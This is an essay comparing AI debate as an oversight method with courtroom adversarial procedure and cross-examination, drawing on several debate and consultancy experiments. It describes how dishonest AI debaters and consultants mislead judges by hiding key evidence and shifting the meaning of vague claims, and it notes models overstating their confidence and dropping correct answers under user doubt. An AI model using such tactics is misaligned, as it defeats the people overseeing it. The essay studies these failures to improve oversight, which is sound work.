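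In AI debates with one correct answer and one incorrect one, the levelling of evidence would usually help the dishonest debater. Many debate experiments give both sides the same amount of space, which prevents the underdog from presenting more. But equal space levels the evidence further, because five quotations on each side look like an even split even when the source text mostly supports one side. The judge has to weigh how strong the points are, since counting them doesn't help.

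In pairs with one partisan and one neutral investigator, the evidence tilted towards the partisan's client by roughly ten percentage points, whether that client's case was weak, even or strong. Lind and colleagues thought such a system might suit a society that wants to favour criminal defendants. The result suggests another risk for AI debate. An honest debater that volunteered the weaknesses of its own case would be in the neutral investigator's position, and the tilt would favour a dishonest opponent that admitted nothing.

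Diamond and Zeisel doubted that real lawyers would behave like the students, who had only one case. An overworked public defender might respond to bad early evidence by seeking a plea bargain and spending the time on a more promising client. This objection applies less to an AI debater, which has no other clients.

### Satisfaction and accuracy

Much of the later work in *Procedural Justice* measured whether people liked a procedure. In one experiment, participants were accused of business espionage in a simulated trial and then rated how fair it had been. Both they and the observers preferred the adversary version. Students in the United States, England, France and Germany also preferred it when Thibaut and Walker asked them to choose among several procedures. Diamond and Zeisel were impressed that students from countries without an adversary system shared the preference, but questioned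 whether college students' preferences represent those of other citizens.

Critics also thought that the experimenters had compared the adversary system with a caricature of the inquisitorial one. In some versions, the "inquisitorial" judge learned about the case only by questioning the parties and decided alone when to stop. In European courts, opposing lawyers propose evidence and may question witnesses after the judge has finished. A preference for the adversary version in these experiments is therefore weak evidence about real courts, and the parties' satisfaction is not evidence that a procedure finds the truth.

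*An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial Versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes* (Block, Parker and colleagues, 2000) measured accuracy directly. Two parties argued over a stake before a referee. One, whom the experimenters called Mr. Wrong, deserved to lose and knew a fact that would discredit his case. In the adversarial version, the parties controlled the whole inquiry and the referee did nothing until the decision. In the inquisitorial version, the referee controlled the inquiry and the parties were only witnesses.

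When only Mr. Wrong knew about the damaging fact, it came out more often under the inquisitorial procedure, and decisions were more accurate. The adversarial procedure did better when the experimenters gave the opponent, Mr. Right, a clue about the fact. An opponent who does not know what to look for adds little, and in the adversarial version the referee, the only other person who might have asked, stayed silent.

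Two AI debaters with the same source text have more information about what the other side is hiding than the party in the experiment who was given a clue. A critic that sees only another model's finished answer, and none of the work behind it, may be more like the party who had no clue. In that case, a judge who can ask questions could be more useful than a second advocate.

When the damaging fact never came out, Block and Parker (2000), in *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, found that deciders did not reason from silence as Shin's arbitrator does. They were more inclined to split the stake equally after an adversarial hearing than after an inquisitorial one. In the version published in 2004, Block and Parker also reported that the inquisitorial deciders were more accurate in these cases, the opposite of what Shin predicted. The adversarial advantage in Shin's model may therefore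 depend on telling deciders explicitly what to conclude from silence.

*Adversarial Competition, Expert Testimony, and Decision Making* (Boudreau and McCubbins, 2008) reports an experiment more favourable to adversary procedure, in which competition led experts to make truthful statements and helped jurors to decide better. Standard models in which speakers can lie without penalty and listeners cannot check what they say had suggested otherwise. Some of this honesty may come from a human reluctance to lie, which an AI system trained only to win may not share.

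### How arguing a side changes the advocate

In the 1973 experiment, Lind and colleagues were surprised to find that partisans passed on slightly more facts that hurt their own clients when they faced another partisan than when they faced a neutral investigator. On a scale where 1 is completely one-sided, they averaged about 0.85 against another partisan and 0.95 against an investigator. Lind and colleagues suspected that these students wanted to win so much that they mistook unfavourable facts for favourable ones. Students who overestimated how many facts were on their side tended to pass on more facts that hurt their clients. Diamond and Zeisel suggested that an advocate may reveal bad news first as a tactic to soften its effect, as defence lawyers do when they ask their own client about a criminal record.

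Later experiments showed that advocates misjudge their cases. *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann, 2020) used a classroom exercise at two leading American law schools. In groups of three, 391 students held a mock Supreme Court argument about insider trading. They were randomly assigned to argue for the government, argue for the defendant or sit as the justice. Most had 15 to 30 minutes to read about the case and ten minutes to argue it, and then they predicted the winner.

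Half of the students who had argued for the government expected it to win, compared with 20 percent of those who had argued for the defendant and 40 percent of the justices. Because roles were assigned at random, the 30-point gap between the two sides cannot come from lawyers choosing clients they already believe in. The gap was about as large in a class that had received its roles five days earlier. Spamann points out that a gap this large could arise even if 70 percent of the students were unbiased.

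Spamann reminded some students before they made their predictions that they were now answering as neutral observers rather than advocates. The reminder had no detectable effect, although the sample was too small to rule out a moderate one.

Melnikoff and Strohminger, in *The Automatic Influence of Advocacy on Lawyers and Novices* (2020), tested whether people can control the bias that advocacy creates. In ten experiments with 3,104 participants, giving people an incentive to argue for someone changed their beliefs about character, guilt and deserved punishment. The bias persisted when the experimenters paid participants to hold true beliefs. It also appeared among professional lawyers, which makes it hard to dismiss as peculiar to students.

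*The Adversarial Bias* (2025), a review in the *Annual Review of Law and Social Science*, extends the claim to how legal actors interpret evidence and to their motives and emotions. It treats the bias as a psychological foundation of American lawyers' combative style and argues that the bias harms the legal process. The bias could also limit the benefit of Findley's alternating public lawyers, since Spamann's students adopted the outlook of a new role within 40 minutes.

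An advocate's partisanship can also affect the evidence. Damaska warned that witnesses who rehearse with a partisan lawyer may unconsciously fill gaps in their memory with what the lawyer seems to expect. In two later simulations, undergraduates watched a film of a fight, talked to a student lawyer and testified a week after seeing the film. Those who had talked to a partisan lawyer slanted their testimony towards that lawyer's client. AI debate avoids this problem when the evidence is a fixed text, because reading a text doesn't change it.

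### Language models that expect to win

Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, looked for a similar bias in language models. They arranged 60 debates among ten models on six policy motions. After each of its three speeches, a model privately stated its chance of winning, from 0 to 100. The two debaters' chances should add up to about 100, but the average total for a pair was about 146 after the opening speeches and 167 after the closing ones, or 72.9 and 83.3 per debater. In 61.7 percent of the debates, both sides finished at 75 or higher.

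High confidence could have been justified if a model was better than its opponent, so Prasad and Nguyen also had models debate copies of themselves. Average confidence still rose from 64.1 to 75.2. When they told the models that their chance of winning was exactly 50 percent, confidence started at 50 and rose to 57.1. Each model gave its estimate after reading one more of its own speeches than of its opponent's, which probably contributed to the increase but doesn't justify it, since the models knew that the opponent would speak too.

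People are also overconfident, though less so than the models. Prasad and Nguyen cite a study in which college debaters put their chance of winning at 65 percent on average, so the estimates of two typical opponents would add up to 130 percent. Among Spamann's students, 50 percent of the government's advocates and 80 percent of the defendant's expected their own side to win, which gives the same total by a rougher measure. The college debaters' estimates varied far more than the models' did.

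The remedies that work also seem similar. When Prasad and Nguyen asked models to consider explicitly why their opponent could win, the models' confidence rose only from 67 to 70 during the debate. Spamann cites an earlier experiment in which negotiators lost their bias after writing down the weaknesses of their own case. Thinking of specific objections appears to help more than a general reminder to be neutral, although the models that considered objections were still too confident at the start.

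These debates can't show whether debaters are more confident when they argue for the true side, because the motions had no correct answers and the AI judges often disagreed with one another. The opposition won about 70 percent of the time, so some opposition debaters had reason to be optimistic, but the two sides of a debate could not both be likely to win. The models, which included o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are also several generations old, and nobody had trained them on debate verdicts.

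If trained debaters behave in the same way, asking each one how sure it is would tell a judge very little. This would be a problem for Irving and colleagues' suggestion that debaters state their confidence in each point. Unless judges penalise overstatement, training on verdicts gives a debater no incentive to admit that it is likely to lose.

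## Reading-comprehension debates and what they suggest for courts

Reading-comprehension questions have correct answers, unlike the policy motions in Prasad and Nguyen's debates. Researchers can also easily create an information gap by giving debaters a story that the judge never sees. Michael and colleagues ran such an experiment at New York University in 2023.

### The New York University experiment

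The stories were science fiction, about 27,700 characters long on average. Most people who had only 45 seconds with the story answered the chosen questions wrong, while every reader with unlimited time answered them correctly. Each debate set the correct answer against a tempting wrong one. General knowledge was little help with invented plots, and in 91 percent of debates the judge's starting estimate was within five percentage points of fifty-fifty.

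Nineteen people served as debaters and judges, including 12 undergraduates from the university's debate team and six members of the research team. In each round, a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotations that the software had checked against the story. The judge could ask questions, stated a probability for each answer, and decided when to end the debate.

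A judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. This penalized confident mistakes heavily. A judge who gave the correct answer a 90 percent probability lost 0.15 points, while one who gave it 10 percent lost 3.32.

The 84 percent accuracy came from 154 debates and the 74 percent from 96 consultancies. If debate made no difference, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 4 percent of the time, which makes this fairly weak evidence. The comparison also wasn't perfectly controlled, because debates began in February but the experimenters developed consultancy only in June, and the group of participants changed over those months. Some debates also shared a story or a question, so they weren't fully independent. Michael and colleagues could only partly correct for these problems.

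Debates were 68 percent as long as consultancies. They averaged 2.7 rounds, compared with four, and revealed 3.5 percent of the story, compared with 5.8 percent. Michael and colleagues suggest that consultants had to quote a lot because judges had little reason to trust their unsupported word. In a debate, a claim became more credible when a well-informed opponent failed to refute it.

A judge who declared fifty-fifty odds at the start and stopped would have scored −1. Debate judges did better than this on average, at −0.89, but consultancy judges did worse, at −1.24, partly because of the penalty for extra rounds.

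### Where the mistakes came from

Michael and colleagues assigned one or more causes to each wrong verdict. Each condition had only about 25 wrong verdicts, so a single case changes these percentages by about four points.

Dishonest consultants fooled their judges 40 percent of the time. In 52 percent of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Nobody else could mention the missing passage, so the judge had to suspect that it existed and ask for it.

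In 46 percent of the debates that judges decided wrongly, the honest debater failed to use important evidence from the story. In 38 percent, the judge overlooked a clear argument from the honest debater. In 33 percent, the judge stopped too early, either after one round or immediately after changing their mind, before anyone could answer their new reasoning. Irving and colleagues had tried to prevent this last error by letting a debate run until neither side had anything useful to add.

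Michael and colleagues expect debate's advantage over consultancy to grow with skill, because honest debaters would make fewer mistakes and consultants would hide evidence more effectively. They acknowledge that dishonest debaters would improve too, and that those in their study may have missed a winning strategy.

The same judges also heard GPT-4, then a leading language model, in both roles. They were 78 percent accurate with debate and 80 percent with consultancy, which is not a significant difference. GPT-4 quoted about a third as much new text per round as human debaters did, and 35 percent of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations. It was also bad at deceiving judges, and an opponent adds little if the judge can already spot the deception. Judges were right 87 percent of the time when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer, and only 74 percent when it argued for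 the right one.

The GPT-4 results fit the prediction about skill, but neither figure differed significantly from the human ones. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), which used a stronger version of GPT-4 as the expert, did find that debate beat consultancy.

### Why other experiments found less

Two earlier experiments used questions from the same collection and found no benefit from debate. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), writers argued for each answer in up to 500 characters and chose up to three supporting quotations. Then 194 online workers had 90 seconds with the whole story. Workers did better when they also had both sides' quotations, but adding the written arguments did not help them further.

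Adding rebuttals didn't make judges more accurate. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired writers to rebut the original arguments and gave judges five minutes for each decision. Judges chose correctly 74.8 percent of the time with quotations alone, 72.8 percent with arguments and 72.2 percent after the rebuttals. None of these differences was significant. When the experimenters penalised wrong answers more heavily, judges abstained more often, but the arguments still had no significant effect on accuracy.

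Michael and colleagues offer three explanations for their better result. Their debaters always had to expect another round of criticism, their judges could ask questions, and their judges never saw the story. The third seems most important because a judge who can skim the story depends less on what the debaters report.

Parrish and colleagues compared arguments plus quotations with the quotations alone, but the New York University experiment had no quotations-only condition. Some of the benefit in that experiment may have come from letting each side choose passages rather than from the argument between them.

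Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used language models as judges and debaters on nine sets of questions and varied what the judge could see. When only the debaters had the source article, debate made every judge but the weakest more accurate than it was unaided. Judges did best when they could read the article themselves.

The other questions, on subjects such as mathematics and logic, had no hidden article. Debate beat consultancy on these, but it had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone. On the text-only questions, GPT-3.5 improved with debate, Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant change, and the weakest judge and Gemini Pro 1.5 did worse. Gemini Pro 1.5 was judging debates between copies of itself, so it had no stronger model to learn from. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael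 called the lack of positive results on such questions a little disappointing.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that critics can help even when the judge sees the full problem. Ethan Elasky, Frank Nakasako and Naman Goyal tested proposer-critic debate, in which one model proposes and defends an answer and another assesses it. The judge was a weaker model, and the problems were programming tasks and visual logic puzzles. The researchers scored judges on a 100-point scale that averages performance on correct and incorrect answers, so a judge that accepts every answer scores badly.

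The critic raised scores by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge, and had no measurable effect in the other two. In the three successful pairings, the critic told right answers from wrong ones better than the judge did when the judge saw only the answer. The judges in these pairings also checked the critic's claims. In full debates, they had verified the answer themselves in at least 91 percent of the correct verdicts that the experimenters reviewed. In one unsuccessful pairing, verification fell from 82 percent in consultancy to 31 percent in debate, because the judge summarised the critic's view instead of testing it.

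Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment can't show which one matters more. Later figures also cast doubt on the importance of checking. In *When does debate help a weak judge*, an update from June 2026, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal report that in one of the successful pairings, the judge was correct in 88 percent of cases when the critic was right and 47 percent when it was wrong. They conclude that the judge was probably accepting the critic's view without checking it, although critics also tend to be wrong on harder questions. A judge may therefore benefit from a good critic simply by deferring to it, which leaves the judge with little protection against a bad one.

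Julian Michael objected that this "just sounds like a scaffolded grader", a marking system with an extra step, because the critic was free to agree with the proposer. The nearest courtroom equivalent of such a critic would be an independent expert whom the judge asks to review one side's claim, not an opposing lawyer.

| Experiment | What the judge could see | Comparison | Effect of debate |
|---|---|---|---|
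| Parrish and colleagues, one and two turns | The story, for a limited time | Quotations without arguments | No significant effect |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | Only what debaters revealed | Consultancy | 84 percent accuracy against 74 |
| Kenton and colleagues, hidden article | Only what debaters revealed | Judge answering alone | Better, except with the weakest judge |
| Kenton and colleagues, no hidden article | Everything | Judge answering alone | Mixed |
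| Elasky and colleagues, code and logic | Everything | Consultant who chooses the answer | Better in three of five pairings |

In an earlier experiment, reported in February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako found that debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions. The debaters chose their own answers, so both could be wrong. In one set of programming debates where both were wrong, judges reached the right verdict 11 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent after hearing two consultants who didn't respond to each other. Elasky and Nakasako think the judge saw two confident models answering each other's objections and assumed one must be right. The New York University judges could safely assume this, because one of the two answers was always correct.

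### Is consultancy a fair comparison?

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that consultancy is probably a weak baseline, because the consultant has to argue for the wrong answer half the time. A judge who always trusts the consultant would score only 50%, even if the consultant knows every answer.

Fabien Roger, in *Open consultancy* (2024), proposed letting the expert choose which answer to defend and rewarding it for being convincing. If true answers are easier to defend, training should teach even a scheming expert to choose them. This could work better than debate when the judge is erratic. Suppose true arguments are only slightly more convincing on average, and the judge's reaction to any one argument is mostly noise. The honest side would then win only slightly more than half of debates. But an expert that had learned from many verdicts that true answers are rewarded slightly more often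 would choose the true answer every time.

One of the New York University researchers replied that the even split starts both procedures at 50 percent, which makes it easier to measure what the judge learns from each. If an expert instead chooses freely which answer to defend and is right 90 percent of the time, a judge can be 90 percent accurate by deferring, without supervising anything. The researcher added that open consultancy should be compared with an equally open form of debate.

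Another commenter questioned Roger's assumption that the truth is more convincing when nobody opposes it. An expert could give a non-mathematician an equally plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational or that it is irrational. The listener might accept either argument alone and need to compare them to see which is better.

Kenton and colleagues compared open debate with open consultancy, in which the consultant defends the answer the model itself would have given. On questions about an article hidden from the judges, that answer was right 88 percent of the time, and judges were more accurate overall with open consultancy than with open debate. But they tended to believe the consultant whether it was right or wrong. Compared with open consultancy, judges in open debate did slightly worse when the model's chosen answer was right and much better when it was wrong.

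Suppose an expert answers 88 of 100 questions correctly. A judge who always agrees with the expert scores 88 percent but catches none of the 12 mistakes. A judge who accepts 90 percent of the right answers and rejects two thirds of the wrong ones scores about 87 percent and catches 8 of the 12. The second judge is slightly less accurate but far more useful for training, because the first would reward every mistake.

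Roger's objection therefore weakens the claim that debate makes judges more accurate overall, but not the claim that it helps them catch an expert's errors. The objection applies less to the gains in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, because the consultant in that study already chose its own answer. In the three successful pairings, the critic reduced the rate at which judges accepted wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points.

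On mathematics, however, some of debate's apparent benefit came from consultancy lowering judges' scores. Elasky and colleagues found that in all three mathematics pairings, judges scored lower after a model defended its answer than after seeing the answer alone. In one, they scored 75 with the answer alone, 68 after consultancy and 75 after debate, so the critic only offset the effect of the one-sided defence. Consultancy did not lower scores in most of the programming and logic pairings.

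### One-sided hearings

Courts also decide some matters after hearing only one side. To get a search warrant, a police officer typically gives a magistrate sworn reasons for the search. The person whose home would be searched is absent, because a warning would give them time to hide evidence. Michael and colleagues compare debate with trials, not warrant applications, but a warrant application resembles consultancy more than any trial does. The magistrate hears one informed party that wants a particular decision, and nobody present has a reason to mention what that party left out.

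If the 52 percent of mistaken consultancies are a guide, a magistrate's main difficulty would be missing evidence. The law's usual safeguard, the oath, deters false statements more directly than omissions. An officer who lies under oath risks prosecution, whereas the consultants faced no punishment for lying, so applicants may lie less than consultants did.

The comparison with ordinary consultancy is less exact because police choose which applications to make. There is no reason to expect half of them to be unjustified. The magistrate is more like Kenton and colleagues' judges in open consultancy, who hear from a party that is often right. A high approval rate could mean that the police bring sound applications or that the magistrate would approve almost anything.

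People find it hard to supervise an adviser who is usually right. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which participants answered difficult questions with help from a language model that was right 75 percent of the time. The participants were right 69 percent of the time, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. Those who also read short arguments for both sides were right 73 percent of the time, which was not significantly different from the model alone. In the main experiment that followed, participants became more confident in a model's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. A magistrate who makes further inquiries might likewise become more confident in a bad application.

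*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a similar danger from one-sided advice. Among people with mainstream views on COVID-19, consultancy significantly increased confidence even in judgments that were wrong both before and after it.

A court could appoint a lawyer to oppose search warrant applications, but that lawyer would be worse placed than the debaters in New York, who had read the whole story. The person best able to correct the police account must not be told about the search. A lawyer who saw only the police file could point out its gaps and contradictions but might not know what it omitted. In Block and colleagues' experiment, adversary procedure did worse than inquisitorial procedure when the opponent had no hint of the damaging fact. Giving the lawyer access to the underlying police records may therefore matter more than having a lawyer argue.

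Experimenters could also tell each judge immediately whether a verdict was right. A magistrate who issues a warrant may learn that the search found nothing, but the decision could still have been correct, because the legal question was whether the police had sufficient grounds. If the magistrate refuses the warrant, nobody finds out what the search would have uncovered. The experiments can suggest why a one-sided hearing might go wrong, but they can't provide an error rate for warrants.

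### Hidden evidence and longer trials

The experiments suggest that a second advocate is most useful in a trial when the fact-finder can't examine the evidence directly. A dispute over what thousands of internal emails reveal resembles the hidden-story debates, while a dispute over a two-page contract is closer to the questions on which Kenton and colleagues' judges saw everything. When the fact-finder can read the source, Kenton and colleagues' results favour providing it in full over relying on advocates' extracts. Their judges were language models, though, and a juror may not read a long text with the same care.

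The questions in these experiments also differ from the disputes that reach trial. Michael and colleagues used only questions on which every unhurried reader had agreed. Parties have more reason to settle when everyone can predict the verdict, so many disputes that reach trial are probably ones on which careful readers would disagree. The hidden-story experiments show that advocates can lead a judge to a clear answer in a text, but they don't show that advocates help when the text supports both sides. A court also cannot assume that one side's account is correct. A plaintiff and a defendant may both be wrong about how an accident happened, and the February 2026 results suggest that a lively exchange between them could hide this.

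More argument doesn't seem to help much. Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between one round and three. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen and colleagues, 2024) found that judges were equally accurate after one-turn and two-turn debates. In the successful pairings in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, judges reached the same verdict with and without rebuttals 94 to 99 percent of the time.

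The early stopping in New York seems to suggest the opposite, but Michael and colleagues identified it by reading the debates that judges got wrong, and they didn't test whether another round would have corrected the verdicts. An extra round might correct some judges who had stopped too soon and mislead others who had been right. The possibility of another round may also matter even when nobody uses it, since debaters who expect a reply have a reason not to lie in their opening statements.

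This gives courts reason to doubt the value of repeated argument over the same evidence, but not of longer trials in general. An extra day of trial often brings a new witness or document, whereas a rebuttal in the programming debates gave the judge no new source material. The stakes were also lower than in court. New York University paid its judges by the hour regardless of their scores, and a wrong verdict affected only their standing on a leaderboard. A court may think a final reply is worth hearing if it prevents even one wrongful conviction in a hundred trials, but most of these experiments were too small to detect a benefit of that size.

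## Cross-examination in court and in AI debate

In cross-examination, a lawyer questions a witness who has testified for the other side. John Henry Wigmore, an American scholar of evidence law, called it "the greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth." He also admitted that lawyers abuse it, and thought it might in some ways fill the place that torture held in medieval Europe. The law professor Jules Epstein writes that its value has become mythic, and that judges treat it as both a necessary and a sufficient test of many kinds of evidence.

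The US Supreme Court relied on cross-examination in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). Two children with serious birth defects and their parents had sued the maker of Bendectin, a morning sickness drug, and offered eight experts who linked the drug to the defects. The Court told trial judges to screen scientific evidence for reliability, and expected cross-examination, contrary evidence and careful jury instructions to deal with any weak science that still got through.

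According to 11KBW's *Expert witness*, the UK Supreme Court held in *TUI v Griffiths* (2023) that a party who disputes an expert's evidence must normally challenge the expert in cross-examination. Judges in the New York University debates took much the same view when a debater left an opponent's claim unchallenged.

### Committing to details too early

The biblical story of Susanna shows how questions can expose a lie. Two elders accuse her of meeting a lover under a tree. Daniel separates them and asks each one which tree it was. One says a mastic and the other says an oak. The elders had agreed on the accusation but not on the tree, because they didn't expect anyone to ask.

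A truthful witness can answer a surprise question from memory, while a liar has to invent an answer without knowing what it will later have to fit. Each invented detail might contradict a document, another witness or the liar's own earlier testimony. A lone witness is harder to trap than the two elders were, because a single person remembers their own earlier answers and can often guess where the questions are leading.

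### Questioning a saved copy

Researchers at OpenAI met this difficulty in 2019 when they had people debate physics problems. Dishonest debaters made vague statements and later chose whichever meaning suited them. To prevent this, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues proposed in *Writeup* (2020) saving a copy of a debater whenever it makes a statement. The opponent can later question that copy, which has no record of what was said afterwards. The judge reads only the exchanges that a debater chooses to quote, so the questioning takes little of the judge's time.

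Suppose Alice claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are four: 2, 3, 5 and 7. She says that three are no greater than 5 and two are between 5 and 10. If Bob disputes the second figure, Alice replies that she was including 5, so 5 and 7 make two. If Bob objects that she has counted 5 twice, she replies that "between" excludes it. Each reply sounds reasonable, and a judge who sees only one of the two disputes may not notice that the replies conflict.

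Bob can instead ask a saved copy of Alice whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5. The copy answers without seeing which objection he will make. If it answers no, he disputes the count, and if it answers yes, he disputes the addition. The copy could answer at random, but the proposed rules let Bob put the same question to about ten fresh copies and choose which answers to quote. If each copy has an 80 percent chance of answering yes, there is about an 89 percent chance that ten copies will give him both answers, and he could then show the judge the contradiction.

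In this example, Bob could have asked Alice what she meant before objecting. That becomes impractical when a statement contains more ambiguities than the debate has room to resolve. Barnes and colleagues found several reasonable meanings in the phrase "the displacement due to the iceberg" alone.

In theory, saved copies also let debate settle more kinds of questions. In the wedding example, an advocate could hand the judge a seating plan for 200 guests. Suppose instead that there are too many guests for anyone to write out a plan, but a short rule determines who is an enemy of whom. Alice claims that some plan keeps all the enemies apart. In an ordinary debate, Bob would name two enemies, and Alice would put them at different tables, making up the plan as she went along.

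Bob asks one saved copy of Alice where the first guest sits and another copy where the second guest sits. Neither copy knows what the other was asked, so they can give reliably consistent answers only if they work from a plan Alice had already chosen. If no plan keeps all enemies apart, Alice's plan must seat at least one pair of enemies together, and Bob asks about that pair.

Problems like this, where the proof of a "yes" answer may be exponentially long, make up a class called NEXP. NEXP contains PSPACE, the class the 2018 debate game can handle, and computer scientists believe NEXP is larger. Barnes and colleagues report a proof that cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP. Theorists had already shown in 1990 that a limited checker can verify answers to NEXP problems by questioning two provers who cannot communicate, much as Daniel questioned the elders separately.

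The result assumes debaters have unlimited computing power, since Bob has to know Alice's entire unwritten plan to find the pair of enemies she seated together. Barnes and Christiano conclude in *Debate update* that if the honest debater's power is limited, a judge can essentially trust only what that debater has enough computing power to verify. Cross-examination can stop a debater from changing its story, but it doesn't help an opponent who doesn't know where the story is wrong.

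### Jurors and flawed science

The Supreme Court's faith in cross-examination depends on lawyers asking the right questions and jurors understanding the answers. LSU Law's *Cross-Examination* notes that the theory assumes lawyers know enough about a technical subject to recognise the truth.

The psychologist Margaret Bull Kovera gave lawyers a description of a study that was either sound or flawed. She reports in the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court* that 95 percent said they would ask the judge to exclude it, and the study's quality made no difference. The questions they planned to ask seldom mentioned flaws in the study's design, and they challenged the design as often when the study was sound as when it was flawed. A juror therefore learns very little about a study's quality from hearing a lawyer attack it.

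Experimenters can write better questions than these lawyers did, but that doesn't always help. *Reasoning about scientific evidence* (Kovera, McAuliff and Hebert, 1999) used a sexual harassment case in which an expert described an experiment, and varied how well the experiment measured what it was meant to measure. Cross-examination did not make mock jurors more sensitive to the difference, but cues such as whether other scientists accepted the research did influence them.

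Cross-examination was more effective at exposing a simpler flaw, a missing control group. *Evaluating the Influence of Daubert's Cross-Examination Safeguard on Attorneys' and Jurors' Judgments* (Austin, 2013) describes an experiment in which students heard either detailed questions about an expert's methods or an attack on the expert's credentials. Students who heard the detailed questions rated the sound study above the flawed one, while those who heard the attack rated both highly.

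Austin, who later published as Jacqueline Chorn, then worked with Kovera on two subtler problems. An expert had measured a student's intelligence, either with a test that gave inconsistent results or while expecting a particular result. *Is cross-examination an effective means to educate jurors*, a summary from Palo Alto University, reports that cross-examination did not help 192 mock jurors evaluate the test, even though the expert admitted under questioning that her expectations could have made it invalid. Having a judge ask the questions instead of a lawyer didn't help either.

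The project's report in the research-grant database Grantome adds that jurors could generally recognise what the expert had said about the test's quality. They seem to have heard the admission without understanding why it mattered. In the same project, 95 lawyers gave the inconsistent test lower ratings but did not write questions that would have exposed the problem to a jury.

Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene (2017), in *Individual versus group decision making*, found a clearer benefit. They put 192 students into 32 juries for a case about whether chemicals had caused a worker's cancer. One expert relied on a good study of rats, and the other on a study that had no control group, gave the rats unrealistic doses and had not been peer reviewed. A lawyer questioned both experts about their credentials and fees, and half the juries also heard a lawyer expose the flaws in the weak study.

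The table gives the jurors' average ratings of the two experts' credibility on a six-point scale.

| What jurors heard about the weak study | Expert with the good study, before and after deliberation | Expert with the weak study, before and after deliberation |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about its flaws | 4.52, then 5.07 | 4.45, then 3.52 |
| No questions about its flaws | 4.64, then 4.76 | 4.88, then 4.36 |

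Jurors who had heard about the flaws still rated the two experts almost equally until they deliberated. Perhaps the jurors who had understood the questions explained them to the rest. If so, a judge who decides an AI debate alone would miss part of the benefit of cross-examination. Even with deliberation, only 13 of the 32 juries agreed on the verdict that the better study supported.

The experiment's design also favoured cross-examination, because no lawyer attacked the methods of the good study. Real lawyers would probably have done so, since some found fault with Kovera's sound study. The Supreme Court's other suggestion, contrary evidence, has a similar weakness. Kovera reports in *Expert Evidence* that hearing an opposing expert made jurors more sceptical of expert evidence in general instead of better at judging its quality.

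### How questions can discredit the truth

Jurors who cannot follow the evidence may judge a witness by their manner, but people are poor at detecting lies this way. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined experiments in which more than 24,000 people tried to tell lies from truths without special aids or training. The participants were right 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They correctly identified 61 percent of the truths and 47 percent of the lies.

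Good questions can give jurors better evidence for judging a witness. Austin describes a 1979 experiment by Wells, Lindsay and Ferguson in which cross-examiners asked eyewitnesses either leading questions, which suggest their own answers, or neutral ones. Mock jurors were more likely to believe accurate witnesses, and less likely to believe inaccurate ones, when the questions were leading.

But a question can also damage a witness without revealing anything. In a 1990 experiment by Kassin, Williams and Saunders, which Austin also describes, a lawyer began by attacking an expert's credibility. Readers of the transcript then thought less of the expert, even if the expert denied the accusation or the lawyer withdrew the question after an objection. The same tactic did not affect the alleged victim's credibility.

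Thompson and Scurich (2019), in *How Cross‐Examination on Subjectivity and Bias Affects Jurors’ Evaluations*, tested more substantive questions. Jurors at a county courthouse found a forensic dentist less credible after a lawyer asked about the subjectivity of his methods and his exposure to information that might have biased him. Doubting him makes sense if bias affected his conclusion, but the drop in credibility alone cannot show whether it did.

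Cross-examination can also change what an honest witness says. Zajac and Hayne (2003), in *I Don't Think That's What Really Happened*, interviewed five- and six-year-olds about a visit to a police station and later challenged their answers as a defence lawyer might. The children often changed their answers, correct ones as well as wrong ones. Children this young are an extreme case, but the result supports Frankel's worry about honest witnesses.

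### Whether a saved copy does better

A saved copy of an AI debater can answer new questions from the position it held when it was saved. Barnes pointed out in an interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan that nobody can save a copy of a human witness. The nearest thing American lawyers have is a deposition, in which a witness answers questions under oath before the trial. A lawyer can use the transcript to expose a later change of story, but only on points that somebody asked about in the deposition.

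Barnes and colleagues needed a substitute when people played the debaters. If a debater gave an answer the opponent hadn't expected, they returned to the earlier round, fixed the answer and replayed the debate from there. This relied on good faith, since a losing debater could have kept asking to go back.

Saved copies should also be harder to wear down with repeated questions than a child witness, because each copy starts fresh, with no record of the answers other copies have given. A leading question could still sway a copy. Language models have sometimes abandoned correct answers merely because a user expressed doubt. Training debaters on verdicts would discourage this, because giving up a correct answer could lose the debate.

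The rule that lets Bob choose which answers to quote poses a more serious danger. Suppose an honest debater misreads a complicated question 3 percent of the time. If Bob asks ten copies, there is about a 26 percent chance that at least one will contradict the others. Barnes and colleagues tell judges to assume that one debater is perfectly honest and to rule against anyone who has clearly lied or misled them, so the honest side could lose the debate over a single slip. Showing the judge all ten answers would reveal that nine agreed, but the judge would have more to read.

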